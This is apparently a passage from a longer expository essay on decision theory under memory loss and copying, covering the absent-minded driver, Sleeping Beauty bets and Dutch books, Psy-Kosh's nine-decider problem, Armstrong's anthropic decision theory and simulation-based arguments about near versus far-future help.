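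He has also kept his credence at 3/5, although it would be 3/4 if he continued only a third of the time. With a credence of 3/4, he would want q to be 1/2. If he keeps revising this way, q approaches 4/9, where he no longer wants to change it, but a trip is then worth only about 1.19.

He might instead let his credence vary with q. His expected payoff at the wheel is then (8q − 6q²)/(1 + q), which is highest when q is about 0.53. At that q, a trip is worth about 1.28, still less than 4/3. A commenter on Wei Dai's LessWrong post *The Absent-Minded Driver* explained that a trip past both exits involves two decisions but pays only once. Every trip that pays anything reaches the second exit, so the numerator counts each payoff twice and equals 2V(q). The driver is maximising his average payoff per exit seen, when he should care about his average payoff per trip.

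The same distinction explains why the driver thinks 4/3 is a fair price for giving up the trip when he is at the bar, but would refuse it at the wheel. The computer scientists Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern noticed this change, and Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) discuss it in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, their reply to critics. The nine trips pay 12 units in total, or 4/3 each. If he averages over the fifteen exits he sees, the six trips that pay something each count twice, and the average is 24/15 = 1.6. In *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), Aumann, Hart and Perry make the general point that absent-mindedness can change probabilities even when no new information arrives.

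### Changing one exit at a time

In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) argue that planning and acting involve different considerations but don't conflict. In their view, the driver controls only what he does at his current exit, so he should compare leaving and continuing there while assuming that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other exit.

If he continues and this is the first exit, he expects 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2. If it is the second, he gets 1. So

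continue: 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5

leave: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5

At p = 2/3, the driver is indifferent between continuing and leaving, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. In general, the advantage of continuing over leaving is (4 − 6p)/(1 + p), which is the slope of V divided by the expected number of exits he sees. The only stable plan is 2/3, because he would now prefer to continue if he had planned a lower p, and to leave if he had planned a higher one.

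Piccione and Rubinstein had included the same fix near the end of their original paper, and thanked Robert Aumann and Roger Myerson for helping to shape it. Stable plans are what Cooper and colleagues call ratifiable policies, and when the copies are exact, the best plan is always stable.

The repair does need the right credence. An alternative, in the spirit of SSA, divides the probability of each possible trip equally among the exits seen on that trip. At p = 2/3, the driver's credence in being at the first exit is then 2/3. Continuing is worth 5/3 and leaving 4/3, so a CDT driver abandons the plan. But this credence works for an EDT driver, who treats his choice as settling what happens at both exits. With it, he values every plan at exactly V(p) and chooses p = 2/3. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, study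 both pairings, CDT with the earlier credence and EDT with this one.

| What the driver varies | How he sets his credence | Probability of continuing | Average payoff per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole plan, from the bar | Not needed | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| Both exits | Fixed at 3/5 | 1/3 | 1.00 |
| Both exits, revising until he stops | Updated after each revision | 4/9 | 1.19 |
| Both exits | By exits seen, changing with q | 0.53 | 1.28 |
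| The present exit only | By exits seen | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| Both exits | By trips, divided among exits | 2/3 | 1.33 |

Aumann, Hart and Perry's repair also depends on the driver being able to randomise. If he can't, he has no stable choice. When he plans to continue, his credence is 1/2 for each exit, so leaving seems to be worth 2 and continuing only 1. When he plans to leave, he must be at the first exit, so continuing would let him leave at the second and get home. Piccione and Rubinstein think the paradox is strongest in this case, and they don't see why a definition of rational choice should require the ability to randomise. An EDT driver who can't randomise continues, since he compares 1 for continuing at both exits with 0 for leaving at the first.

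### Stable plans that are not the best

The absent-minded driver problem has only one stable plan, but other problems have several, as Dorothea's did. Suppose the driver passes two identical junctions and turns left or right at each. Two left turns have a payoff of 1, two right turns have a payoff of 4, and one of each has a payoff of 0. If he plans to turn left and assumes he'll do so at the other junction, turning right at this one would reduce his payoff from 1 to 0. Always turning left is therefore stable, even though always turning right has four times the payoff.

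An EDT driver avoids this trap by assuming that he'll turn the same way at both junctions. But EDT doesn't help when the agent can tell the two choices apart. In one of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, an agent makes one move, forgets it, and then makes a different kind of move. An inferior pair of moves is stable because she can't improve on it by changing either one alone. In the version of EDT that Tewolde and colleagues use, her choice of one move is no evidence about the other, since she knows which one she is making.

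One response is to ignore stability and follow the best plan. This is essentially what UDT recommends, and Wei Dai asks in his post why Aumann, Hart and Perry didn't consider having the driver remember or recompute the plan at each exit. The driver would then not need the probability that he is at the first exit. One commenter found this unsatisfying as an account of what the driver should believe.

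Recomputing the plan is easy with two exits but can be very hard in larger problems. Tewolde and colleagues show that finding the best plan is NP-hard, even when every choice looks the same to the agent. Efficient methods exist for an agent who forgets nothing. A forgetful agent can still look for a stable plan under CDT by repeatedly making small improvements.

### One choice or two

Aumann, Hart and Perry's repair assumes that the driver's present choice doesn't affect what he does at the other exit. They call the alternative a "mysterious psychic process", since he isn't at the other exit and can coordinate the two choices only in advance. Piccione and Rubinstein reply that their critics' view is just as mysterious. They find it odd that a driver who changes his mind now should be sure he won't do so again when he later faces exactly the same situation. They see some appeal in both assumptions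 and don't think either is always right, but they agree that it's right to commit to the best plan in advance.

Milano and Perea (2023) raise a similar objection in *Rational updating at the crossroads*. They argue that the people at the two exits are stages of one person who reasons in the same way, so if one chose differently, the other probably would too. They recommend continuing with a probability of about 0.53 when the driver decides at an exit, but accept that 2/3 is best when he plans in the bar. They don't think this is inconsistent, because the driver learns when he sees an exit that he isn't already on the road to the disastrous area.

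In Milano and Perea's main argument, a bookmaker offers the driver one bet in the bar and another each time he sees an exit, on whether he'll end up somewhere safe (at home or the motel). They prove that he must double his odds of safety on seeing an exit to avoid accepting bets that are certain to lose money overall. If p is 2/3, his odds should go from 2:1 to 4:1. This is a good argument for the credence of 3/5, but a driver can have that credence and still follow Aumann, Hart and Perry. The odds double because a safe trip includes two of the roadside bets, but he receives the payoff for getting home only once.

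Piccione and Rubinstein also offer a case where the driver does control the later exit. A program tells him to continue with probability 2/3 at each exit. Before it acts, he can type Y to keep the program or N to replace it for the rest of the trip with one that uses another probability, say 1/3. If he assumes he typed Y at any earlier exit, typing N raises his expected payoff from 1.6 to 1.8, as before.

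This time the temptation is partly justified. If he always types N, he averages 1, but if he types N a quarter of the time, he averages 1.375, more than under the original best plan. The keyboard gives him a new way to treat the exits differently, because he'll sometimes accept the program at the first exit and replace it at the second. Whether he has counted the second exit twice therefore depends on what he can change. In the original problem he has a single probability for both exits, while here he has two separate opportunities to change what happens at the second.

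The economist Itzhak Gilboa took the opposite approach and treated the driver as two agents, with chance deciding which of them reaches an exit first. Each takes the other's behaviour as given, and in the equilibrium where both behave alike, each continues with probability 2/3. In another equilibrium, which a single driver can't reproduce, one agent always leaves and the other always continues. The average payoff is then 2, because half the time the agent who leaves is second and gets them home. Piccione and Rubinstein object that Gilboa's game doesn't match any physical description of the driver, and that it rules out by definition the possibility of controlling a later choice.

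### Forgetting and copying

Gilboa's agents describe copies more naturally. Suppose a company puts one copy of a driver at each exit to steer a passing car by remote control. The second copy acts only if the first lets the car continue, neither knows which exit it is at, and both want the car's owner to get home. The plan's expected value is still 4p − 3p². A copy that has to act should still assign a credence of 1/(1 + p) to being at the first exit, and it can still count the second exit twice.

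Game theorists represent both cases with the same decision tree. They put two points of choice in one "information set" when the agent can't tell them apart, whether the points are two moments in one life or two separate bodies. Piccione and Rubinstein note that in 1957 the mathematician John Isbell had already interpreted forgetting as an organisation whose members share the same interests but can't communicate well enough to act on different instructions.

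Tewolde and colleagues apply the same model to software that runs in many places. For example, the designers of a recommendation system that runs separately on many phones may want to learn what people like. They would learn very little if every phone showed the same item, so each phone should choose at random, even though all of them run the same program. An agent who never forgets does not need to randomise in this way.

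The equivalence covers what the agents know, but copying can still change what they want. The driver's two choices affect the same person, while two copies might each care only about themselves, as the twins did. With memory loss, the first choice can also still causally affect the second. A driver might make a resolution that persists after he forgets the exit, or leave himself a note, which is why Piccione and Rubinstein have to rule out such aids. Copies in separate rooms can't affect each other in these ways, so a CDT agent has a better reason to hold the other copy's choice fixed.

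In both versions, the agent's choice affects how many implementations there are, whereas the number of times Sleeping Beauty wakes depends only on a coin toss. The statistician Leonard Savage's standard theory of expected utility requires the states of the world to be independent of the act, but "I am at the second exit" can be true only if the agent continued at the first.

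## Sleeping Beauty's bets and the nine deciders

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, researchers put a woman called Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget the waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Every waking seems the same to her, and she knows the arrangement in advance. In a 2000 paper, the philosopher Adam Elga asked how confident she should be, on waking, that the coin landed heads.

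Armstrong turns this into a decision by offering her a ticket at every waking. The ticket costs x and pays 1 unit if the coin landed tails. Suppose Beauty wants the largest total profit from the experiment. She will do the same thing at every waking, so if she buys at all, she buys one ticket after heads and two after tails. On Sunday, her expected profit from a plan of buying is

½ × (−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2

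The profit is zero when x is 2/3, so the ex ante optimal policy is to buy below that price and refuse above it.

### Four ways to price the ticket

Elga argued that Beauty's credence in tails should be 2/3 when she wakes. The researchers could toss the coin after Monday's waking, so if someone told her it was Monday, she should think heads and tails equally likely. If the coin landed tails, she has no reason to think Monday more likely than Tuesday. She must therefore give equal credence to the three possible wakings, two of which follow tails. David Lewis replied that her credence should stay at 1/2, because she already knew she would wake and so learns nothing relevant when she does. Armstrong points out that long-run frequencies don't settle the matter, because tails accounts for two thirds of the wakings but only half of the experiments.

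To price the ticket, Beauty also has to decide how many tickets to count. Let t be her credence in tails, and let n be the number of purchases she credits to her choice if the coin landed tails. Buying is then worth tn(1 − x) − (1 − t)x, and she breaks even at

x = tn / (tn + 1 − t)

| Credence in tails | Tickets counted after tails | Expected gain from buying | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|---|
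| 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 − x | 2/3 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 1 − 3x/2 | 2/3 |
| 2/3 | 2 | 4/3 − 5x/3 | 4/5 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 − x | 1/2 |

The pattern is easier to see in odds. The coin alone gives odds of 1:1 for tails. A thirder's credence doubles those odds, and so does counting both tickets. A CDT thirder and an EDT halfer each double the odds once and reach 2:1, which corresponds to a price of 2/3. An EDT thirder doubles them twice and reaches 4:1, and a CDT halfer stays at 1:1.

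Suppose the ticket costs 0.75. An EDT thirder expects to gain 4/3 − 5/4, or about 0.083, so she buys. After heads she loses 0.75, and after tails she makes 0.25 on each of two tickets. Her average result is

½ × (−0.75) + ½ × 0.50 = −0.125

so double counting costs her an eighth of a unit per experiment. A CDT halfer makes the opposite mistake. At a price of 0.60 she refuses to buy, and so gives up an average profit of 0.10 per experiment.

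### Bets that lose for certain

A critic can make both mistakes look worse with a Dutch book, a set of bets that someone accepts one at a time but that together lose money whatever happens. Conitzer's *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2015) describes one that Christopher Hitchcock published against halfers in 2004. On Sunday, Beauty takes a bet that wins 15 on tails and loses 15 on heads. At each waking, she takes a bet that wins 10 on heads and loses 10 on tails. She ends up with −15 + 10 = −5 if the coin lands heads and 15 − 10 − 10 = −5 if it lands tails.

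A CDT halfer thinks each of these bets is exactly fair, so a tiny bonus would make her accept them all. But an EDT halfer assumes that if she accepts the waking bet now, she also accepts it at any other waking, so she values the bet at ½ × 10 − ½ × 20 = −5 and turns it down. Frank Arntzenius had already pointed out in 2002 that halfers who follow EDT calculate this way.

Briggs (2009) constructs a matching Dutch book against EDT thirders in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*. (The chapter has the same title, *Putting a Value on Beauty*, as a paper Briggs published in 2010.) Sunday's bet now wins 15 on heads and loses 15 on tails, while each waking bet loses 20 on heads and wins 5 on tails. Beauty again loses 5 either way. An EDT thirder values the waking bet at 2/3 × 10 − 1/3 × 20 = 0, so accepts it for a tiny bonus. The waking bet is equivalent to buying 25 tickets at 0.80 each, the highest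 price justified by double counting, whereas Hitchcock's is equivalent to selling 20 tickets at 0.50.

Briggs concludes that causal decision theorists should be thirders and evidential decision theorists should be halfers. Both then bet at what Briggs calls "thirder odds", accepting a bet exactly when

Σ P(w) × N(w) × X(w) > 0

Here P(w) is the probability of world w, ignoring who or when one is. N(w) is the number of wakings in w, and X(w) is what the bet pays at each waking. A CDT thirder includes the factor N(w) in her credence, while an EDT halfer includes it in the consequences of her bet.

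Briggs shows that this way of betting is safe by comparing Beauty with an imaginary person who bets only once in each world, for stakes scaled up by the expected number of wakings. Paul Teller proved in 1973 that nobody can make a Dutch book against such a person if she updates her credences in the standard way. Any Dutch book against Beauty would also give one against the imaginary person, so nobody can make a Dutch book against Beauty either.

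The result holds only if Beauty is certain that she bets the same way at every waking she can't tell apart from the current one. Accepting a bet must give her no evidence about the coin and have no effects beyond the stated payoff. She must also know the terms on which the bookmaker will approach her.

Joseph Halpern's proposed Dutch book against thirders shows why Beauty needs to know the terms. On Sunday, she takes a bet that wins 15 on heads and loses 15 on tails, and on Monday she takes one that loses 20 on heads and wins 10 on tails. Together, the bets lose 5 whether the coin lands heads or tails. But if the bookmaker comes only on Mondays and she knows it, she can infer from his arrival that it is Monday. Her credence in tails then falls to 1/2, and she refuses the bet. If he instead comes every time she wakes, she ends up 5 ahead after tails. Hitchcock's solution is for the bookmaker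 to sleep and forget on the same schedule as Beauty, so that she learns nothing from his offer.

Briggs also argues for the same pairings from accuracy. The Brier score measures how wrong a credence is by squaring its distance from the truth value (1 or 0). If Beauty's credence in heads is h, she scores (1 − h)² at a heads waking and h² at each tails waking. Her expected total score is ½(1 − h)² + h², which is lowest when h is 1/3. If she averages the two tails wakings, her expected score is ½(1 − h)² + ½h², which is lowest when h is 1/2. Briggs thinks that a causal decision theorist should add up the scores, because an inaccurate belief on Monday doesn't cause one on Tuesday, and that an evidential decision theorist should average them. This seems less convincing than the argument from bets, because Beauty's winnings do add up, but it is less clear whether holding the same wrong belief twice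 is worse than holding it once.

*Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* grants that an EDT halfer would refuse a bet of Hitchcock's kind, but holds that Beauty should follow CDT anyway and that losing money doesn't make her irrational. This is similar to the view that selfish twins should defect even though cooperating twins do better. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) instead defends halfing by arguing that CDT isn't a suitable theory for Beauty's problem. *Bayesian Beauty* (2020) argues that the thirders' answer follows from standard Bayesian principles once one represents the problem correctly, which would explain why Dutch books don't work against it.

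### Rooms of different colours

Briggs's pairing of EDT with halfing becomes unstable when Beauty's wakings look different. In Michael Titelbaum's variant, Technicolor Beauty, a friend rolls a die. If the roll is odd, Beauty sees red paper on Monday and blue paper on Tuesday, if she is awake then. If it is even, the friend swaps the colours. When she sees red, she can rule out heads with an even roll. The three remaining possibilities are heads with an odd roll, tails with an odd roll and tails with an even roll. They started out equally likely, so by Briggs's rule for halfers, her credence in tails is now 2/3.

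Seeing red paper gives her no evidence about the coin by any ordinary standard, and blue paper would have had the same effect. She can also produce this effect without a friend, by tossing a coin ten times at each waking. The two sequences will almost certainly differ, and seeing any particular sequence will move her credence in tails very close to 2/3. A thirder's credence is 2/3 throughout. Briggs counts this stability as a reason, though perhaps a weak one, to prefer CDT to EDT.

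Not all halfers accept this way of extending their view. John Pittard has argued for a version of halfing on which Beauty's credence stays at 1/2 after she sees the paper. In *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*, Conitzer (2015) argues against the rule that Briggs uses. Conitzer's Dutch book against EDT avoids this dispute by using a case where halfers and thirders should have the same credences.

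In that case, Beauty always wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, again without remembering Monday. One coin makes Monday's room white or black. Another decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. Before the experiment, a bookmaker offers her a bet that costs 20 and pays 42 if the second coin lands on grey. Each time she wakes in a white or black room, he offers her one that costs 24 and pays 33 if it landed on opposite. If she accepts everything, her results are:

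| Bet | Second coin: grey | Second coin: opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | +22 | −20 |
| Bets in white or black rooms | −24 | +9 + 9 |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

She would take Sunday's bet, which has an expected profit of 1. Suppose she then wakes in a white room. Three possibilities are equally likely: white then grey, white then black, and black then white. Her credence that the coin landed on opposite is therefore 2/3. Under CDT she considers only the bet in front of her, which has an expected payout of 2/3 × 33 = 22 and costs 24, so she refuses.

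Under EDT, she notices that her situation would be just the same in a black room apart from the colour. If she accepts here, she would presumably accept there as well. She calculates

2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4

and accepts, although a plan of always accepting this bet has an expected value of ½ × 18 − ½ × 24 = −3. She gets the wrong sign because being in a white room rules out the sequence black then grey. That is the only sequence in which accepting in a black room loses money, so the black-room bets she includes in her sum are all winning ones.

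Briggs's proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that Beauty always has the same information when she wakes. Conitzer suggests how a CDT thirder might explain the difference. In the original problem, an EDT halfer counts the effects of her choice too many times and gives too little credence to worlds with many wakings, and these two mistakes cancel. With coloured rooms, each world has only one waking that she could be having now, so her credence is right. But she still makes the first mistake, because she counts the effects in the other room, and no second mistake cancels it.

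The argument depends on her choice in one room being evidence about what she does in the other. An evidential decision theorist could avoid the Dutch book by insisting that her choice is evidence only about wakings with exactly the same information. Conitzer finds this unreasonable. If someone sees Kim being kind to a person on her left, it would be absurd to conclude that she is kind to people on her left but nothing about how she treats people on her right. If a brain scan showed that different parts of Beauty's brain make her decisions in white rooms and black rooms, the Dutch book would fail. But the scan could instead show that colour has no influence on her decisions, and a single such case is enough to be a problem for EDT.

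The evidence doesn't need to be conclusive either. Suppose she thinks her choices in the two rooms match with probability r, whichever choice she makes here. The advantage of accepting is then 12r − 8, so she accepts whenever r is greater than 2/3.

Conitzer gets the same result without memory loss by replacing Beauty with two women, White and Black, who wake in separate rooms and bet from a joint account. Only White wakes with probability 1/4, only Black with probability 1/4, and both with probability 1/2. If they are psychological twins who follow EDT, they calculate as Beauty did and lose 2 for certain. He is more cautious about calling them irrational, since rational people sometimes do badly as a group. But the usual example is the prisoner's dilemma, where the players want different things, while White and Black want the same thing.

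All this counts against an evidential decision theorist who updates on the colour of her room. If she chose a policy on Sunday, as UDT recommends, she would compare −3 with 0 and refuse the coloured-room bets. Conitzer also grants that the argument doesn't seem to apply when a choice is evidence about something other than similar choices, such as a brain lesion. CDT faces similar criticism. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a single choice in which an agent who follows CDT loses money in expectation, and extends it to a Dutch book over time.

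### Nine deciders and one donation

Beauty's tickets pay out separately, so two of them bring in twice as much as one. The LessWrong user Psy-Kosh devised a problem in which up to nine people make the same decision, but there is only one payout. Ten people who care about the same charity go into separate rooms. An organiser tosses a fair coin. After heads he picks one person at random to be a "decider", and after tails he picks nine. He tells each person only whether she is a decider, then asks each decider to say yes or no. If they all say yes, he donates $1,000 to the charity after tails but $100 after heads. If they all say no, he donates $700 either way. If they disagree, he donates nothing.

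Before the toss, the group can see that it should plan to say no:

yes: ½ × 1,000 + ½ × 100 = 550

no: 700

Then one of them learns that she is a decider. This was nine times as likely after tails as after heads, so her credence in tails rises to 0.9. If she assumes that any other deciders will answer as she does, she gets

yes: 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 100 = 910

no: 700

Every decider can do the same calculation, and if they all act on it, the charity gets $150 less on average than under the plan. Nobody has lost any memories or met a copy of herself, and each decider has updated on ordinary evidence.

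In the LessWrong discussion *solve psykoshs nonanthropic problem*, one commenter denies that $910 is the expected donation, because the group gets the larger payment only half the time, however confident a decider is about the coin. The $910 is the average donation per decider. Two runs, one with heads and one with tails, have ten deciders in total. Nine see a donation of $1,000 and one sees a donation of $100, which averages to $910. The charity receives $1,100 from the two runs, or $550 per run. The absent-minded driver case raised a similar problem with averages per exit and per trip.

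Over many runs in which everyone always says yes, one of the ten, say Alice, is a decider half the time. In those runs the average donation is $910, which is $210 more than the group would have got by saying no. In the other half, the coin probably landed heads, and the average is 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 100 = $190, which is $510 less than the group would have got by saying no. When Alice learns that she is a decider, she stops considering the half of the runs that contains most of the losses from saying yes. Conitzer's Beauty goes wrong in the same way when she sees a white room and rules out the one sequence in which a bet in a black room loses.

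One way to restore the plan is to divide responsibility for the result among the people who decide. After tails, each decider takes credit for a ninth of the donation:

yes: 0.9 × 1,000/9 + 0.1 × 100 = 110

no: 0.9 × 700/9 + 0.1 × 700 = 140

These are the original figures of $550 and $700 divided by 5, the expected number of deciders, so the ranking is the same as the plan's. Dividing by nine cancels the ninefold increase in the odds of tails. Armstrong notes that an agent's decisions depend on how much responsibility she takes for a joint choice, as well as on her credences.

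Whether she is entitled to divide the credit is a harder question. Dividing it would be natural if the organiser picked one decider at random and followed her answer. Her answer would then always matter after heads but have a one in nine chance of mattering after tails, so given that it mattered, heads and tails would be equally likely. But under Psy-Kosh's rules, any one of the nine can reduce the donation to nothing by disagreeing with the others. If a CDT decider expects the others to say yes, her own yes is worth $910 to the charity and her no is worth 0.1 × 700 = $70. If she expects them to say no, her no is worth $700 and her yes is worth $10. Both policies are therefore ratifiable, and a CDT decider who expects the others to follow the worse one has no reason to switch to the better one.

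*Reflective consistency, randomized decisions, and the dangers of unrealistic thought experiments*, a reply to Yudkowsky's treatment of a related puzzle, defends something close to standard Bayesian decision theory, adding only the option of choosing at random. It rejects Yudkowsky's proposal that agents act as if they controlled all similar decision processes, and warns against thought experiments that are unrealistic in ways that affect the analysis. Randomising can't improve on the plan in Psy-Kosh's problem, because it makes disagreement likely. If each decider says yes with a probability of about 0.71, the average donation falls to about $160, its lowest value for any probability.

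According to another comment in the Psy-Kosh discussion, the problem is mathematically the same as one in which the coin decides whether to copy a person nine times. The best plan is the same in both cases, but a halfer would have different credences. If the coin determines whether one decider or nine come into existence, she keeps a credence of 1/2 in tails. Under EDT she then compares $550 with $700 and says no. If the ten people exist anyway, even a halfer should accept that her credence in tails is 0.9, and under EDT she says yes. So Briggs's pairing of halfing with EDT gives the right answer when the coin determines how many deciders exist, but the wrong one when the ten people exist anyway.

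### Choosing without a self-locating credence

Armstrong responds to this kind of trouble by leaving out self-locating credences. His anthropic decision theory uses the agent's values, facts about which decisions are linked, and the probabilities an outsider would assign to the coin. He describes it as UDT applied to problems of this type.

He derives most of his results from three assumptions:

- An agent can commit herself to a future decision, unless her future self will have different preferences or won't remember the commitment.
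- Agents who face the same choices, with the same probabilities and consequences, should choose alike however their situations came about.
- Agents should also choose alike if their situations have the same possible combinations of decisions and the same utilities for each agent under each combination.

With the assumption about commitment, Beauty can settle on Sunday what she will do at every waking. If she wants to maximise the money going to some cause, she calculates 1 − 3x/2 and commits to buying below 2/3. A total utilitarian, who adds up everyone's wellbeing, does the same. (Armstrong has a machine sell the tickets, since a thorough altruist would also care about the seller's profit.)

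An average utilitarian who regards her Monday and Tuesday selves as two people reaches a different answer. After tails, each of them gains 1 − x, and so the average gain is 1 − x too. Her expected utility is

½ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x) = ½ − x

and she pays at most 1/2. She looks like a CDT halfer, but in her case there is no mistake. An extra purchase that leaves the average unchanged is worth nothing to her.

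Her price of 1/2 holds only if she averages over the Beauties and nobody else. Suppose she also cares about M outsiders, whom the tickets don't affect. After heads the average loss is x/(1 + M), and after tails the average gain is 2(1 − x)/(2 + M). She breaks even at

x = (2 + 2M) / (4 + 3M)

which is 1/2 with no outsiders, about 0.65 with ten, and close to 2/3 with a great many. SSA's reference class raises a parallel difficulty, and Armstrong suggests that the class plays much the same role as the set of people an agent cares about.

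In Bostrom's "incubator" version, the coin determines whether one or two identical people come into existence, so there is no Beauty on Sunday to make a commitment. Armstrong's second assumption handles this case. He asks whether Beauty, on waking, should pay to briefly recover her memories from before the experiment to help her choose. It seems that she shouldn't, because she wouldn't learn anything useful from them. So the incubator's people should choose as they would if they had started as one person who could plan for them.

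Armstrong thinks the Dutch books of Hitchcock and Briggs need an assumption about values too. These arguments add up the losses of Monday's Beauty and Tuesday's Beauty, which makes sense if each cares about their combined total. If neither cares what happens to the other, it is less clear who has lost the money.

The third assumption is the most controversial. Armstrong grants that a causal decision theorist could object that treating the agents' decisions as linked seems to build evidential reasoning into the theory. He replies that even she would want other people, including her own future copies, to follow the principle, so she could think of it as a deal that benefits everyone who accepts it. This is a good reason to want the deal in force, but a weaker reason to follow it for someone who wakes up alone in a room, cares only about herself, and can't affect whether the others keep their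 side.

For agents who aren't identical, Armstrong relies on "self-confirming linkings", which are restrictions on the agents' joint decisions that hold if both agents believe them. Suppose each of two agents has an independent 50% chance of valuing the ticket at an extra 0.05. They can safely believe that they will make the same choice at any price below 2/3 or above 2/3 + 0.05, because acting on that belief makes it true. Between those prices, acting on the belief can make it false, because an agent who values the ticket more would buy it and one who doesn't would not. Agents who want different things may also prefer different linkings and have to negotiate over them, a problem he leaves aside.

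Selfish agents are harder to analyse, because identical people can have conflicting interests if each wants everything for "me". Armstrong names the two possible people in the incubator Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. Both exist after tails, but only one exists after heads, and it is equally likely to be either. He distinguishes two kinds of selfishness. A physically selfish Sleeping Beauty cares only about Sleeping Beauty, and is indifferent to a world where only Snow White exists. A psychologically selfish Sleeping Beauty also ignores Snow White when both exist, but if only one person exists, she cares about that person, whichever it is.

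| World | Probability | Total utilitarian | Average utilitarian | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Sleeping Beauty exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | −x | −x |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 2 − 2x | 1 − x | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| Highest price she will pay | | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Both kinds look like ordinary selfishness in a world without copying, but they lead to different prices. Armstrong takes this to show that selfishness isn't a stable concept. Ordinary self-interest may not determine how to extend it to worlds with copying.

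Some ways of extending it also lead to inconsistency. Suppose someone cares only about herself and averages over the people she might be until she learns which one she is. Before she learns her name, she will pay at most 1/2 for a ticket. If she learns that she is Sleeping Beauty, she drops the world where only Snow White exists and will pay up to 2/3. The same happens if she learns that she is Snow White. So she refuses a ticket at 0.60, knowing that she would want it whichever name she heard. Armstrong's psychologically selfish agent avoids this by continuing to count the world where only the other woman exists, which is odd for a selfish person.

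The choice of definition matters a great deal in Bostrom's case of the presumptuous philosopher. Two theories of the universe are equally plausible, but one implies vastly more observers than the other. The philosopher follows SIA and is almost certain that the larger universe is real, so he dismisses even strong experimental evidence against it. In Armstrong's simplified version, there is one such philosopher in the small universe and a trillion trillion in the large one. If the philosopher is a total utilitarian, he will bet on the large universe at odds of a trillion trillion to one. Armstrong thinks this is no longer so strange, because if the large universe is real, a trillion trillion people win the bet.

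Armstrong says that a selfish philosopher will bet at even odds, since he cares about only one of the winnings. By Armstrong's own definitions, that is true only of a psychologically selfish philosopher. Suppose that any of the trillion trillion could have been the one who exists in the small universe. A physically selfish philosopher almost certainly wouldn't exist in that universe, so he has almost nothing to lose there and accepts the same enormous odds as the total utilitarian.

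## Short-lived simulations and the choice between near and distant benefits

Some people believe that to do the most good, they should focus almost entirely on the far future. If humanity spreads into space, its descendants could vastly outnumber everyone alive now, so even a slight influence on their lives might be worth more than any help given today. Brian Tomasik (2016), in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, calls the extreme form of this view "far-future fanaticism". He argues that it overlooks how many implementations a decision made today may have. If most copies of a person live in short simulations, each copy can help the people around her, but most can't influence the far future because their simulations end too soon.

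### The simulation argument

Bostrom's simulation argument starts from the idea that an advanced civilisation could simulate people like its own ancestors in enough detail that they would be conscious and unable to tell that they were simulated. With enough computing power, it could create far more of these people than ever lived in its real past. Bostrom concluded in 2003 that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilisations die out before they can run such simulations, almost none of the survivors choose to run many, or almost everyone with experiences like those of people today is in a simulation.

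The argument doesn't settle which of the three is true. According to *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, Bostrom puts the probability that we are in a simulation at around 20%. In *Summary: Simulation expectation*, Riley Harris explains a paper by Teruji Thomas and notes that the argument can only be as strong as one's belief that simulated people outnumber the rest.

Tomasik's argument also requires most simulations to be short. He thinks they probably are, because a civilisation can run many short simulations with the computing power needed for one long one. Robin Hanson had already argued in *How To Live In A Simulation* (2001) that if few simulations last through all of human history, someone who might be in one should expect her world to end sooner, and so should "live more for today". Hanson considered a single person who is unsure whether she is in a simulation, while Tomasik asks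 what changes if she decides for all her copies.

### One actor or all her copies

In the simplest version of Tomasik's calculation, the population of the Earth today counts as 1 unit. There are four other quantities:

- N is the size of the far future in those units (not, as in earlier sections, the number of implementations).
- f is the fraction of N made up of simulated people who think they live on Earth at about the present time.
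- i is how many times more intense the experiences of future people are.
- e is the fraction of a person's intended influence that survives into the far future.

If each simulation contains the whole population of the Earth, there are Nf simulated Earths and one real one, so each person has Nf + 1 copies, counting herself.

Suppose an agent thinks of herself as just one of these copies and follows CDT. Near help is worth 1 to her, because it works on whichever Earth she is on. Far help is worth Nie if she is on the real Earth and nothing otherwise. Her credence in being on the real Earth is 1/(Nf + 1), or about 1/(Nf) when Nf is large, so

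far ÷ near = 1/(Nf) × Nie = ie/f

Now suppose she thinks of all the copies as deciding together. Near help is worth Nf + 1, because every copy gives it. Far help is worth Nie, because the copy on the real Earth also acts on the decision. So

far ÷ near = Nie/(Nf + 1) ≈ ie/f

If f is 10⁻⁴, i is 10² and e is 10⁻⁶, then ie/f is 1 and the two kinds of help are worth the same. For example, if N is a trillion, there are 100 million simulated Earths, and far help from the real one is worth 10¹² × 10² × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁸. A single actor multiplies this by her one in 100 million chance of being on the real Earth and gets 1, the same as the value of near help. An agent who decides for all her copies compares 10⁸ for far help with 10⁸ for the near help that all the copies give. Without any simulations, far help would be 100 million times better.

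Making the future bigger doesn't break the tie. If N is a thousand times larger, both the stakes in the far future and the number of copies giving near-term help are a thousand times larger.

The two routes agree because the first takes an average over the Nf + 1 copies and the second takes a total. Without the approximation, both give Nie/(Nf + 1). The CDT agent in Newcomb's problem who might be a simulation also used an average where the others used a total.

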